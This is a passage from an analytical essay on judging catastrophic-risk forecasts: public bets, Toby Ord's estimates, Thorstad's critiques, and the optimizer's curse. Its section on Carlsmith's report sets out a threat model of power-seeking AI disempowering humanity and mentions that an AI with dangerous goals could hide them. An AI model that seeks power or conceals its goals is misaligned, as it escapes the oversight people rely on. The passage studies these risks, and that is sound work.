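The only way to test the shuttle's official failure odds of 1 in 100,000 was to compare them with the record of other rockets and ask whether anything about the shuttle could justify a figure thousands of times lower. NASA's answer was that the shuttle carried people. Extra care for a crew is a good reason to expect fewer failures, but it doesn't show how many fewer to expect.

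The members of Lewis's group disagreed about nuclear power, but they could all look at the control-rod calculation, see which bound was absurd and work out what a different average would give. They called the report "inscrutable" and had trouble following any calculation from start to finish, but they still produced a list of specific errors that could be corrected.

The study's summary charted early deaths but left out cancers. Scoring the core-melt probability against later accidents would never have exposed that choice, so a reader had to compare the summary with the study's tables. The omission was a failure of communication, as a defender might say, but careless communication should sometimes have made reactors look more dangerous than the study found. The failings that the NRC acknowledged in the summary all made reactors look safer. That pattern suggests that the authors wanted to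 reassure people, though it doesn't show that they wrote anything they believed to be false.

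## Two public bets: metal prices and bioterror

The officials who gave odds for the shuttle and for reactors owed nobody money if those odds were wrong. When a forecaster and a sceptic bet on whether a disaster will happen, whoever is wrong has to pay. People who challenge forecasters to bet usually hope this will discourage claims the forecasters don't believe. Two well-known challenges of this kind are the economist Julian Simon's bet with the biologist Paul Ehrlich over metal prices and the astronomer Martin Rees's bet with the psychologist Steven Pinker over a biological disaster.

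### Five metals for ten years

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), Ehrlich warned that population was outgrowing the food supply. He also wrote that if he were a gambler, he would take even money that England would not exist in 2000. Simon believed raw materials would not become more expensive in the long run, and offered to bet on that instead. Ehrlich could choose any raw materials and any date more than a year away.

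With help from his colleagues John Harte and John Holdren, Ehrlich chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. On September 29, 1980, they bought $200 worth of each metal on paper, $1,000 in all. Ten years later, Simon would pay the difference if the same metals cost more than $1,000, adjusted for inflation, and Ehrlich's side would pay it if they cost less.

All five metals became cheaper in real terms. Chromium's nominal price fell only from $3.90 to $3.70 a pound, but after inflation the drop was about 40%. Tin fell from $8.72 to $3.88, a real drop of over 70%. In October 1990 Ehrlich mailed Simon a cheque for $576.07 to cover the basket's loss of nearly 58% of its real value.

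Ehrlich paid but did not concede the argument. He maintained that metal prices were a poor measure of the environmental damage that worried him, and pointed out that the prices of the same five metals had risen between 1950 and 1975. He and the climatologist Stephen Schneider then challenged Simon to bet $1,000 on each of fifteen trends over ten years, including higher temperatures, less cropland per person and more deaths from AIDS. Simon refused. He compared himself to someone who predicts better performances at the next Olympics and is then offered a bet on the condition of the track.

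Simon would have lost on eleven of the fifteen trends, according to a 2021 analysis by Pierre Desrochers, Vincent Geloso and Joanna Szurmak. But those losses would not have refuted him, because his own theory predicted some of the trends. For example, farmers who grow more food on each acre need less cropland per person. His refusal is also poor evidence that he doubted his own views. The two men disagreed about what to measure, and a bet can't settle that because bettors have to agree on a measure first.

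### The same bet in other decades

The result also depended on the starting year. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, replayed the bet with the same five metals for every ten-year period from 1900 to 2008. Ehrlich's side would have won 61 of the 99 periods, with an average return of 12.8%. The decade from 1980 to 1990 was one of the fifteen worst for his side, and 1998 to 2008 was the best. Metal prices respond to recessions, cartels and speculation as well as scarcity.

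Kiel and her co-authors concluded that in gambling it is better to be lucky than good. Their claim that Ehrlich would have won a majority of the bets "by a wide margin" is harder to accept, because the bets overlap. The periods 1980 to 1990 and 1981 to 1991 share nine years, so the 99 results are far from independent. The data contain only ten complete, separate decades. Kiel and her colleagues cite an earlier article in which McClintick and Emmett looked at separate decades and found that Simon would have won five of the ten in the twentieth century, as well as a single bet over the whole century.

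The winner depends on the dates chosen. The investor Jeremy Grantham found that if the original bet had run until 2011, Simon would have lost on four of the five metals. The economist Mark Perry found a marked downward trend in a broader commodity index from 1934 to 2013.

Simon's win should therefore change a reader's mind only a little. Suppose the reader starts out undecided and thinks Simon's side would win the bet in 60% of decades if his theory is right and in 40% if Ehrlich's is right. One win for Simon should then raise the reader's confidence in his theory from 50% to 60%.

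In 1996 Simon bet David South, a forestry professor, $1,000 that the real price of timber would fall over five years. He paid in 1997 because he expected to lose. Kiel and colleagues report that most environmental economics textbooks include the metals bet. Readers who know only about that bet are subject to a selection effect, because they haven't seen the one Simon lost.

### A million casualties by 2020

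In *Our Final Century* (2003), Rees put the odds that our present civilisation would survive to 2100 at no better than fifty-fifty. Civilisation could collapse without everyone dying, so some summaries are wrong to treat this as a 50% chance of extinction. Nobody can score the forecast until the century ends. Rees also made a prediction with a much earlier deadline on Long Bets, a website where people stake money on predictions and the winnings go to charity.

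Rees predicted that one act of bioterror or "bioerror" would cause a million casualties within six months, and that those six months would begin by the end of 2020. By "bioerror" he meant an accident with the same effect as an attack. In 2017, Pinker bet $400 against this prediction.

*Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021), which the two men wrote together, presents each man's case. Pinker argued that few people want senseless destruction, and that fewer still have the skill and discipline to engineer a dangerous germ. He thought an extreme and specific kind of event was unlikely to happen if it never had before. The largest bioterror attack in his list of precedents had made 751 people ill and killed none, so Rees was predicting something over a thousand times larger. Rees replied that rare, extreme events account for most of the risk from pandemics, so a long run of good years can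 create false confidence. Pinker also complained that "moral market forces distort the odds", because people see pessimists as responsible and optimists as naive. He was accusing pessimists in general of bias, which neither result of the bet could have confirmed.

COVID-19 was easily large enough to satisfy the prediction, but Rees had excluded natural pandemics, so the winner depended on whether the virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. When the bet came due in January 2021, most experts thought the virus had jumped from animals to people, which would have made Pinker the winner. He and Rees immediately agreed to wait for better evidence.

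In 2022 they agreed to settle the bet by the end of 2024. Rees would win if at least two of eleven named public health agencies had stated that a laboratory leak was more likely than not. Matt Ridley, a science writer and a friend of both men, reported in December 2024 that none had done so. The list included China's disease-control agency and Public Health England, which no longer existed. Ridley believes the virus came from a laboratory, so he thought Rees should win but was about to lose under this rule.

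The bettors partly agreed with him. Rees told Ridley that the odds had tilted towards a laboratory origin. Pinker expected to win under the rule, but said of his own view, "I'd now go with .6 for the lab leak." Neither seems to have announced a final result since the deadline passed. If the agencies had not endorsed the laboratory theory by then, Pinker won, but his win would not show that the theory was false.

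When no undisputed fact can settle a bet, the bettors have to rely on somebody's opinion, which creates its own problems. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made another bet on the origin of COVID-19, and a poll of superforecasters settled it. He explained in the blog's *Open Thread 446* that he had kept the terms secret for two years to avoid biasing the result.

### What the bet says about fifty-fifty

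Even a clear result would have been weak evidence about Rees's odds for the century. A 50% chance of collapse over a hundred years corresponds to a constant risk of about 0.7% a year. If biological disasters account for half of that risk, and one in twenty disasters with a million casualties ends civilisation, disasters of that size would occur in about 7% of years. The chance of having none in the eighteen years from 2003 to 2020 would then be 27%. If one in five ended civilisation, such disasters would be rarer, and the chance of having none would be 73%.

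Nobody knows which ratio is closer to the truth, so eighteen years without the event Rees described would be compatible with the fifty-fifty estimate. A win for Rees would not have confirmed the estimate either, because civilisation survived COVID-19, which was far larger than that event.

The bet is also a poor guide to how likely Rees thought the event itself. Each man stood to lose the same amount, and someone who cares only about the money should accept equal stakes only on an event that seems at least 50% likely. But the sum was small and Rees wanted people to take the danger seriously. If he had put the chance at only 20%, his expected loss would have been

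0.8 × $400 − 0.2 × $400 = $240,

which is a modest price for publicizing a warning. He said that he fervently hoped to lose.

Larger, unequal stakes reveal more about what the bettors believe. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes a bet on whether American output per person will grow by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that it will, and the economist Benjamin Moll and one partner staked $240,000 that it won't. MacAskill's side breaks even at a probability of 60,000 / 300,000, or 20%. If the bettors care mainly about the money, his side puts the chance above 20% and Moll's side below. The bound is rough because MacAskill's side would collect its winnings in a much richer country, where the money might matter less to them.

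### Paying people for correct answers

Experiments on political knowledge give better evidence that money changes what people claim to believe. Democrats and Republicans often disagree about facts, such as whether inflation fell under President Reagan. Some may be cheering, meaning that they give the answer that flatters their party without believing it.

Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) tested this in two experiments in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*. Marginal Revolution's *Partisan Bias Diminishes When Partisans Pay* (2013) describes the first. One group answered factual questions about politics. The other group answered the same questions and entered a raffle for a gift card, in which each right answer improved their chance of winning. The raffle cut the gap between the parties' answers by more than half.

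In the second experiment, the researchers also paid some people a smaller amount for answering "don't know". Without that payment, someone who doesn't know the answer loses nothing by guessing in their party's favour. With both payments, the gap shrank by about 80%. Much of the apparent disagreement therefore came from people who knew the answer but didn't give it, or who didn't know.

Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, found a similar effect in two nationally representative surveys about the economy. Supporters of the president's party usually report better economic conditions than its opponents do. Offering some respondents money for accuracy narrowed the gap significantly, as did showing others an on-screen appeal to be accurate. Since the appeal worked without money, not all the biased answers can have been deliberate. Prior and colleagues found that many partisans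 had treated questions of fact as requests for an opinion.

The effect of payments varies a lot with the subject. In an experiment on expected inflation, which is a forecast rather than a known fact, payments reduced the gap between the parties by about 70%. In four experiments with 3,364 Americans who judged whether political headlines were true, payments reduced partisan bias by about 30%.

Paid respondents may report what they think the researchers will mark as correct rather than what they believe. The headline experiments give this objection some support. People paid to pick out headlines that their political allies would like became less accurate about which headlines were true, so payment can reduce accuracy as well as improve it. *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, a 2019 review article, raises the separate problem that some people have no belief on a subject until they are surveyed, and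 then make up an answer on the spot. For them, payment may change the belief instead of revealing one they already held.

These results suggest that some alarming or reassuring claims about technology also express support for a side. A campaigner who says that a technology will "probably" kill millions may be showing which side she is on, and might give a lower figure if she had to pay for errors. But the political experiments tested ordinary citizens, mostly on questions whose answers the researchers could look up. Researchers can't soon pay forecasters for accuracy about 2100, because the answers aren't known yet.

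### Betting on the end of the world

Bets on human extinction have the further problem that a pessimist who wins can't collect. The website Long Bets once carried a prediction that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would destroy the Earth within ten years. Econlib's *A betting arena* (2010) called it the silliest bet on the site because winning it would mean nothing.

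One solution is to bet on an earlier event that both sides would survive, as the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano did when they bet on AI's performance at the mathematics olympiad. Another is for the doubter to pay first. The pessimist can use the money in the meantime, and repays a larger sum if the world doesn't end.

Bryan Caplan, an economist who thinks the fear of AI is fanciful, published the terms of a bet of this second kind (Caplan 2017). He paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world before January 1, 2030. The world will not count as ended if there are still "biological humans running around on the surface of the Earth".

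The terms seem to imply that Yudkowsky gave the end of the world at least a 50% chance, since he received $100 and risked $200. But he also got the money thirteen years early. Consider a pessimist who would rather have a dollar now than anything less than $1.05 next year. To that person, $200 in thirteen years is worth only

$200 / 1.05¹³ ≈ $106

today, even if the world is certain to survive. The bet is then attractive at any chance of doom above about 6%. Someone equally happy with a dollar now or in 2030 would need a chance above 50%.

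Shorter bets are more revealing. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan describes a bet he made in 2026, with less than four years to run. He paid $250 to another pessimist, Greg Colbourn, who will owe him $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives until the same date. Someone who discounts the future by 5% a year should take Colbourn's side only if the chance of doom is above about 40%.

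Both bets are in effect loans. Yudkowsky is paying about 5.5% interest a year after inflation, and Colbourn about 20%. A pessimist who can borrow from a bank at a lower rate should do that instead, since the bank couldn't collect after the end of the world either. Caplan takes the fact that people who predict doom don't borrow heavily as a sign of insincerity, but few lenders will make large, long-term loans without security. In an online discussion of a similar bet, one pessimist said he could borrow only against his cryptocurrency, at about 10%. Caplan also has to trust that the pessimist will keep enough money to repay him. Requiring the pessimist to set that money aside would stop him from spending it, which was the point of Caplan paying first.

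The bet also offers the two men unequal gains in reputation. Caplan can say he was right if the world survives, but nobody will be left to credit Yudkowsky if it ends. A pessimist who cares about reputation therefore has a reason to refuse such a bet even when the money looks attractive.

### Why winning bets is not the same as calibration

A bet is a better test of sincerity than of calibration. Ehrlich chose the metals and paid when he lost, which is good evidence that he believed his forecast, though the sum was small. But motivated reasoners usually believe their conclusions, so they may bet on them willingly. A bet can discourage cheering for one's own side and make strategic misrepresentation more expensive, but it doesn't prevent self-deception.

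Even a long series of bets may not include the stated probabilities a reader needs to judge calibration. Caplan wrote in 2017 that his perfect record in public bets had impressed Yudkowsky. A perfect record shows that a bettor is good at choosing opponents who are wrong, but not whether the bettor thought each win was 60% or 99% likely. Someone who gave each of twenty bets a 60% chance of winning and won them all would be badly calibrated, because a calibrated forecaster would expect to lose about eight.

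## Toby Ord's one in six and the charge of exaggeration

In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. Nobody can score that forecast before 2120, and a bet on it would have the same flaws as Caplan's bets on the end of the world. Critics have therefore examined how Ord arrived at the number, as Lewis's group did with the Reactor Safety Study. Several think he exaggerated, but none has shown that he wanted a high number, and a forecaster could arrive at one without wanting it.

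### Ord's table

For Ord, an existential catastrophe can be extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, or a dystopia that nobody can ever end. His table gives the chance of such a catastrophe from each source over the next century.

| Source | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Unaligned artificial intelligence (roughly, AI with goals that people would reject) | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
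| Unforeseen risks from human activity | 1 in 30 |
| Other risks from human activity, such as dystopias and nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| All natural risks, such as asteroids and volcanoes | 1 in 10,000 |
| Total | 1 in 6 |

If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them strikes is

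1 − (0.9 × 0.967 × 0.967 × 0.98 × 0.997 × 0.9998) ≈ 0.18,

or about 1 in 6. The first four rows supply about 98% of the sum. Asteroids, for which scientists have decent records and models, add almost nothing. Nearly all of the one in six comes from technologies still in development and from dangers that nobody has identified yet.

Ord warned readers not to treat the numbers as completely objective or precise. He wrote that they show the right order of magnitude, but that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". The total risk would be about 6% if every estimate were too high by a factor of three, and about 47% if every estimate were too low by the same factor.

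In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a researcher writing as MichaelA found even this range surprisingly narrow and suspected that uncertainty about whole orders of magnitude might remain after any amount of study. A commenter suggested that the factor of 3 came from rounding to the nearest power of ten, which can put an estimate off by up to √10, or about 3.2. That would explain the caveat, but it wouldn't show that Ord had picked the right power of ten, and it is hard to see how anyone could know the right one for the risk from unforeseen dangers.

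MichaelA also couldn't tell which threats Ord included in his table's largest estimate, the 1 in 10 for AI. Ord wrote mostly about an AI system that seizes control of the future, but he also mentioned other threats, such as people deliberately misusing powerful AI. If the 1 in 10 leaves those out, Ord may think the total risk from AI is higher.

In the same book, Ord told people who work on these risks, "Don't exaggerate the risks." He explained that audiences already tend to dismiss talk of existential risk as hyperbole, and that exaggeration makes it harder for them to notice careful analysis. This advice is some evidence against strategic misrepresentation, since knowingly inflating his numbers would undermine his own stated strategy, but it is not evidence against sincere motivated reasoning.

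### The missing argument for 1 in 30

The philosopher David Thorstad writes a blog series called "Exaggerating the risks". Its early parts deal with climate change and AI, and Parts 9 to 13 deal with biological risk. In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, Thorstad (2023) searched Ord's chapter on pandemics for anything that would support Ord's two estimates.

Thorstad began with Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics. Ord had argued from the fossil record that species like ours rarely die out from natural causes, and conceded that most of the remaining risk must come from a permanent collapse of civilisation. Thorstad replied that Ord had only identified what he needed to argue for. As Ord himself pointed out, the great plagues of the past killed a quarter to a half of the population in some regions without causing a continent-wide collapse. Thorstad found no argument in Ord's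 chapter for a 1 in 10,000 chance that a future pandemic would be so much worse.

On engineered pandemics, Ord discussed laboratory accidents, state weapons programmes and the spread of biotechnology to more people. Thorstad accepted most of the facts but denied that they support Ord's estimate of 1 in 30. Ord concluded from past laboratory leaks that current precautions are too weak for germs that could cause a pandemic at least as bad as the 1918 flu. But nobody thinks a pandemic like the one in 1918 would permanently ruin humanity's prospects. A long study of laboratory risks that the American government commissioned in 2014 considered at most 80 million deaths, about 1% of the world's population.

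Ord also suggested that states might develop a germ that threatened everyone, to use as a deterrent. Thorstad objected that a single sentence isn't enough to support this claim, especially since several states already have nuclear weapons for that purpose. Ord ended his discussion of terrorism by asking what will happen once the people able to start a pandemic include members of a murderous cult, and Thorstad answered that questions are not arguments.

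Thorstad also accused Ord of selecting details that supported his case. Ord described the size of the Soviet weapons programme and its accidents, but not how far it fell short of producing a useful weapon. Ord also wrote that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sought to destroy humanity, which Thorstad says is false. Both examples make the threat look bigger, which could suggest that Ord's errors lean in one direction. However, they are weak evidence of a pattern, because Thorstad was looking for exaggeration and wouldn't have listed errors that made the threat look smaller.

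The researcher James Fodor made a more detailed case against the same estimate. He argued that an engineered pandemic could end humanity only if several conditions all held, each of which he thought unlikely: such a germ is possible, someone is able to make it, someone wants to release it and succeeds, and both governments and medicine fail to stop it. He also objected that Ord counted the would-be attackers whom cheaper biotechnology would help but not the larger number of people who would use it for defence. But Fodor was mainly arguing about extinction, which he thought would require a germ to kill more than 99.9999% of people, whereas Ord's estimate also includes a collapse that leaves many survivors.

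### The replies to Thorstad

When an admirer reposted Thorstad's article on the Effective Altruism Forum, readers raised several objections. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members prioritize existential risk. Thorstad had written that nobody would expect an existential catastrophe in 10,000 repeats of the COVID-19 pandemic. Steven Byrnes pointed out that COVID-19 killed well under 5% of the people it infected, and argued that the right comparison is 10,000 different natural pandemics, some far deadlier. He added that evidence about amateur biology in 2023 can't establish what amateurs will be able to do in 2085.

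A more damaging objection concerned Thorstad's claim that "most experts are deeply skeptical" of Ord's figure. A reader called ClimateDoc checked the part of the series meant to support it and found two papers with seven authors between them, plus a panel of four experts that one of those authors had convened. Another reader, JWS, noticed that Thorstad, who had accused Ord of selective detail, had cited only the half of a forecasting tournament's result that supported his own case. He reported that superforecasters lowered their estimate of the risk of extinction from an engineered pandemic from 0.1% to 0.01%, but not that subject experts raised theirs from 0.7% to 1%.

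The experts' 1% was for extinction by 2100. Ord's question also includes existential catastrophes short of extinction and covers twenty more years, so the experts' figure for it should be at least 1%. Ord's 1 in 30 is therefore at most about three times theirs, which isn't a deep disagreement. But the experts may not be representative, since about 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup. Peeter Laas, a reader with a doctorate in gene technology, agreed with Thorstad and couldn't see the risk getting anywhere near 1%.

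Other writers have treated extinction and existential catastrophe as the same thing. Scott Alexander wrote in *The Extinction Tournament* that Ord had estimated a 16% chance of extinction by 2100, sixteen times the superforecasters' figure. Ord's estimate covers a broader class of disasters over a longer period, which explains some of the gap. It is unclear how much, because Ord's table doesn't separate extinction from collapse and dystopia. The broader definition doesn't justify the 1 in 30 estimate either, since Ord gave no calculation for permanent collapse.

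A reader named calebp complained that Thorstad called 1 in 30 extremely high without offering a number of his own. The omission matters because Thorstad and Ord seem to start from very different probabilities. Thorstad wrote that probabilities can be as small as 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻⁵⁰ and that most events pose no more existential risk than that. To reach 1 in 30, a reader who starts at one in a million needs evidence that is about 34,000 times more likely in a world headed for an existential catastrophe than in one that isn't. A reader who starts at 1 in 300 needs evidence that is only about ten times more likely. The facts in Ord's chapter might be enough for the second reader but not the first.

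Thorstad showed that nobody can derive Ord's figure of 1 in 30 from what Ord wrote. The figure is Ord's judgement, based on facts that his critics mostly accept, and an unsupported figure can be too low as well as too high.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a similar kind of estimate but published his inputs. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), first released in April 2021, divides one path to catastrophe into six premises, which must all hold by 2070, and gives each a probability assuming the earlier ones hold. Carlsmith is concerned with AI systems that can plan, understand the world well enough to gain power in it, and have goals that lead them to seek power people didn't mean them to have.

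Several people reviewed the report, including Thorstad. Later the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters to do the same, and Carlsmith published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 80% | 75% |
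| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 20% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 58% | 0.1% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power in high-impact ways | 65% | 25% | 30% |
| The problem grows until humanity loses control entirely | 40% | 5% | 0.5% |
| This loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 98% |
| Product of the six | 5.1% | 0.2% | 0.00002% |

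For Carlsmith, the product is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051.

With low and high values for each premise, he got results from about 1% to about 40%. He also tried a version with only three premises, partly to see whether the six-part structure was biasing him, and again reached about 5%. This is a weak check, as he admitted, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises. In May 2022 he announced that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. Modest changes to the inputs are enough to produce that increase, since raising just two of the premises from 40% to 57% each would have doubled the result.

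Unlike Ord's single figure of 1 in 30, the table shows where people disagree. The superforecasters gave the first three premises a combined probability of 42%, compared with Carlsmith's 21%. The bigger disagreement was about what happens after unsafe systems exist, above all whether the problem would grow until humanity lost control, which Carlsmith thought eight times as likely as they did. The last premise is partly a moral question about whether a future run by machines would be bad, and Carlsmith saw no strong reason to defer to forecasters on that.

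When asked directly for the overall risk, the superforecasters gave 1%, five times the product of their probabilities for the individual premises. The gap may come from what some writers call the multiple-stage fallacy. People who estimate a chain of steps may forget to assume that the earlier steps have already happened, or may be reluctant to give any step a probability near 100%. Either habit makes the product too small. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump, the eventual winner, a 2% chance of the Republican nomination by assuming he had a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages.

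In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Eli Lifland objected that Carlsmith's way of dividing the problem may push everyone's estimates down. Carlsmith asked what must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, whereas Lifland would rather ask what must go right for humanity to reach a state in which catastrophe is very unlikely. If six things must go right and each has an 80% chance, the chance of failure is 74%. An author can therefore get a low or a high estimate from moderate-looking inputs just by choosing which outcome to break into steps.

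Thorstad's 0.00002% comes mostly from two premises, the third and the fifth. Thorstad (2026) explained his doubts at length in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Carlsmith and others argue that power is useful for almost any goal, so AI systems with many different goals will seek it. Thorstad replied that a thing's usefulness doesn't show that anyone will pursue it by any means. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Carlsmith's conclusion requires AI systems so indifferent to people that they would accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity to gain power. Thorstad agrees that designers will probably get some goals slightly wrong, but he points out that misalignment can be as minor as putting a little too much value on people drinking green tea.

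Thorstad supported this with an informal test based on a thought experiment from critics, in which a machine told to cure cancer quickly gives everyone tumours for research. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would do that, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. This suggests that modern systems can understand an instruction better than critics assumed. His test is poor evidence of what a more capable system would do when acting on its own, and Thorstad noted that a system with dangerous goals would have a reason to hide them. Carlsmith's fourth premise also requires only that some unsafe systems seek power, whereas Thorstad asked for proof that a wide range of them would.

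These objections weaken the case for Carlsmith's 40% and 65%, but they don't establish 0.1%. A reader who finds an argument for danger unconvincing still needs a reason to be 99.9% sure there is no danger. The AI-safety researcher Nate Soares reviewed the same report and gave a figure above 77%, nearly four million times Thorstad's.

The case offers a little evidence about motive. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that employed Carlsmith, paid for the superforecasters' reviews, and he published results that went against him. He said he had moved somewhat towards their estimates, but not heavily. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, and he wasn't sure that skill on short-run questions carries over to long-run ones. He also conceded that if higher numbers from them would have raised his confidence, lower numbers ought to reduce it. A motivated reasoner could break that rule without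 noticing, but too little is known about the size of Carlsmith's adjustment to tell whether he did. The disagreement between Carlsmith and Thorstad, both philosophers, also stayed friendly enough for them to share a book. Carlsmith announced in *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* that an abridged report was to appear in a volume that Thorstad co-edited.

### How a ranking inflates its top entry

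Ranking alone can also exaggerate a risk. Suppose a researcher estimates many threats and is as likely to guess too high as too low on each. The threats she overestimates move up her ranking, so the one at the top is likely to be overestimated. This effect is called the optimizer's curse, and Eliasson and Fosgerau's unbiased planners produced cost overruns in a similar way. The blogger titotal published a simulation of the curse in June 2026 and set out a range of problems with such estimates in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*.

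In titotal's simulation, a researcher estimates the probability that each of 100 threats will cause human extinction. Most have a true probability near one in ten million, and a few are much more dangerous. Each estimate is the true probability multiplied by a random error. The logarithm of the error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, so about 68% of her estimates fall within a factor of 100 of the truth. The simulation caps estimates at 100%. She picks the threat with the highest estimate. Over thousands of runs, she overestimated that threat by a median factor of about 60,000. She typically gave it about a 1% chance of ending humanity, when the true chance was around one in a million.

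The size of that number is less mysterious than it looks. The largest of 100 draws from a bell curve lies, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the middle. With a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, that is

2.5 × 2 = 5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100,000.

The simulated figure is a bit lower because some threats really are more dangerous than others, so the threat with the highest estimate doesn't always have the largest error. The largest of 10 draws is, on average, about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The same arithmetic gives the following overestimates when all the threats are equally dangerous.

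| Typical error (one standard deviation) | 10 threats | 100 threats |
|---|---|---|
| A factor of 3 | 5 times | 16 times |
| A factor of 10 | 35 times | 320 times |
| A factor of 100 | 1,200 times | 100,000 times |

For 10 threats and errors of a factor of 100, titotal's simulation also gave an overestimate of about 1,000 times. For 100 threats and errors of only a factor of 10, his assumptions imply an overestimate of roughly 100 times, well below the 320 in the table, because the truly dangerous threats get the highest estimates more often when errors are smaller.

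One formula in his article doesn't match the text. He draws the true probabilities from a power law, in which the density at x is proportional to 1/x^α, with α = 2. He writes that probabilities ten times higher are ten times less common, which is correct for the share of threats above a given level. But the formula he prints for drawing a threat is

x = x_min × (1 − u)^(−1/α),

where x_min is the smallest probability allowed and u is a random number between 0 and 1. With α = 2, this makes threats above a level ten times higher a hundred times less common. The exponent should be −1/(α − 1). The slip is probably only in the printed formula, because titotal mentions that setting α to 1 causes a division by zero, which happens with the corrected exponent but not with the printed one. It makes little difference to the result. The corrected formula gives a median overestimate of just under 60,000,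 and the printed one gives about 75,000.

The choice of inputs matters far more. One commenter objected that the true dangers in the simulation vary by a factor of only about 100, while the errors vary by a factor of about 100 million, so the errors were bound to dominate the results. In reply, titotal reran the simulation with a wider range of dangers and smaller errors, and the median overestimate was still more than 100-fold. However, he had taken the size of the errors from the spread of experts' answers. Experts who disagree by a factor of 10,000 can't all be right, but the spread doesn't measure how wrong any particular careful forecaster is.

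Ord's table has about ten threats, and its top entry is the 1 in 10 for AI. The arithmetic above would cut that entry to about 1 in 12,000 if Ord is typically wrong by a factor of 100, about 1 in 350 if by a factor of 10, and about 1 in 50 if by a factor of 3, as his own caveat suggests. Even the last correction is too large if the true risks differ as much as his table suggests. The curse is therefore a good reason to lower the top estimate, but the size of the cut depends on Ord's typical error, which nobody can measure because the true probabilities are unknown.

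Threats with more uncertain estimates also tend to be overrated relative to others. In another of titotal's simulations, estimates were typically off by a factor of 10 for half of the threats and by a factor of 100 for the rest. The top threat in the more speculative half looked 175 times as dangerous as the top threat in the other half, but was actually about a quarter as dangerous. Ord rated AI as 100 times as risky as nuclear war. If estimates of AI risk are much less reliable than estimates of nuclear risk, a gap of that size could arise even if nuclear war were the greater danger.

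Researchers repeatedly rank AI and pandemics as the top threats, whereas their rankings should differ if random errors decided which threat came first. According to titotal, existential-risk researchers form a close community and may all have inherited the same early error. Some copying does happen. MichaelA wrote that merely learning Ord's numbers had moved his own views quite significantly towards them. But people would also agree if AI and pandemics really were the largest dangers, and their agreement alone doesn't show which explanation is correct.

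### Modesty that adds risk

A forecaster can also overstate a risk by wanting to seem humble. titotal gives the example of Ed, who is asked for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a huge eruption in the next fifty years. Ed knows little about volcanoes and thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that nothing will happen, so he answers 5%. Scientists put the chance at about 1 in 14,000, so Ed's answer is about 700 times too high.

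Ed treats his ignorance as a reason to think that the eruption is fairly likely. But people can be ignorant about an event and still know that it is rare, as in titotal's example of Vladimir Putin dying next year by slipping on a banana peel. The format of a question can also raise people's estimates, since they give much lower probabilities when asked for "1 in X" odds than for a percentage.

If Ed applied his rule to twenty unrelated disasters, giving each a 5% chance, he would have to accept a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one of them happens. A forecaster can use the same calculation to check whether he is being too modest. Ed's errors would all be overestimates, so a reader who looked only for one-sided error might accuse him of wanting to frighten people.

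Ed could have looked up how often eruptions happen, but no comparable record exists for unaligned AI, so a critic can't show that a forecaster who says 5% is being falsely modest. titotal suggests that once a respected figure has said 5%, others may settle near it because they don't want to seem overconfident either.

### Whether high estimates help the cause

The suspicion that Ord or others inflate their numbers assumes that a bigger risk makes a better case for working on it. This seems obvious, but Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, showed that it often fails. He used a simple model that Ord had helped to develop. Each century that humanity survives has the same value v, every century carries the same risk r of extinction, and nothing of value follows extinction. The expected value of the future is then

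v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries' value. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Let r be the risk in each century and v the value of one century, so that the value of surviving this century is v/r. If someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks unchanged, the gain is f × r multiplied by v/r. The r cancels out, leaving f × v. Halving the risk from 20% to 10% is therefore worth as much as halving it from 2% to 1%, which is half a century's value. When risk is high, the same fractional cut removes more percentage points of risk, but the future it saves is likely to be shorter. If the cut is instead a fixed number of percentage points, a high risk estimate weakens the case for making it. Removing one percentage point is worth a twentieth of a century's value when the risk is 20% and half a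 century's value when it is 2%.

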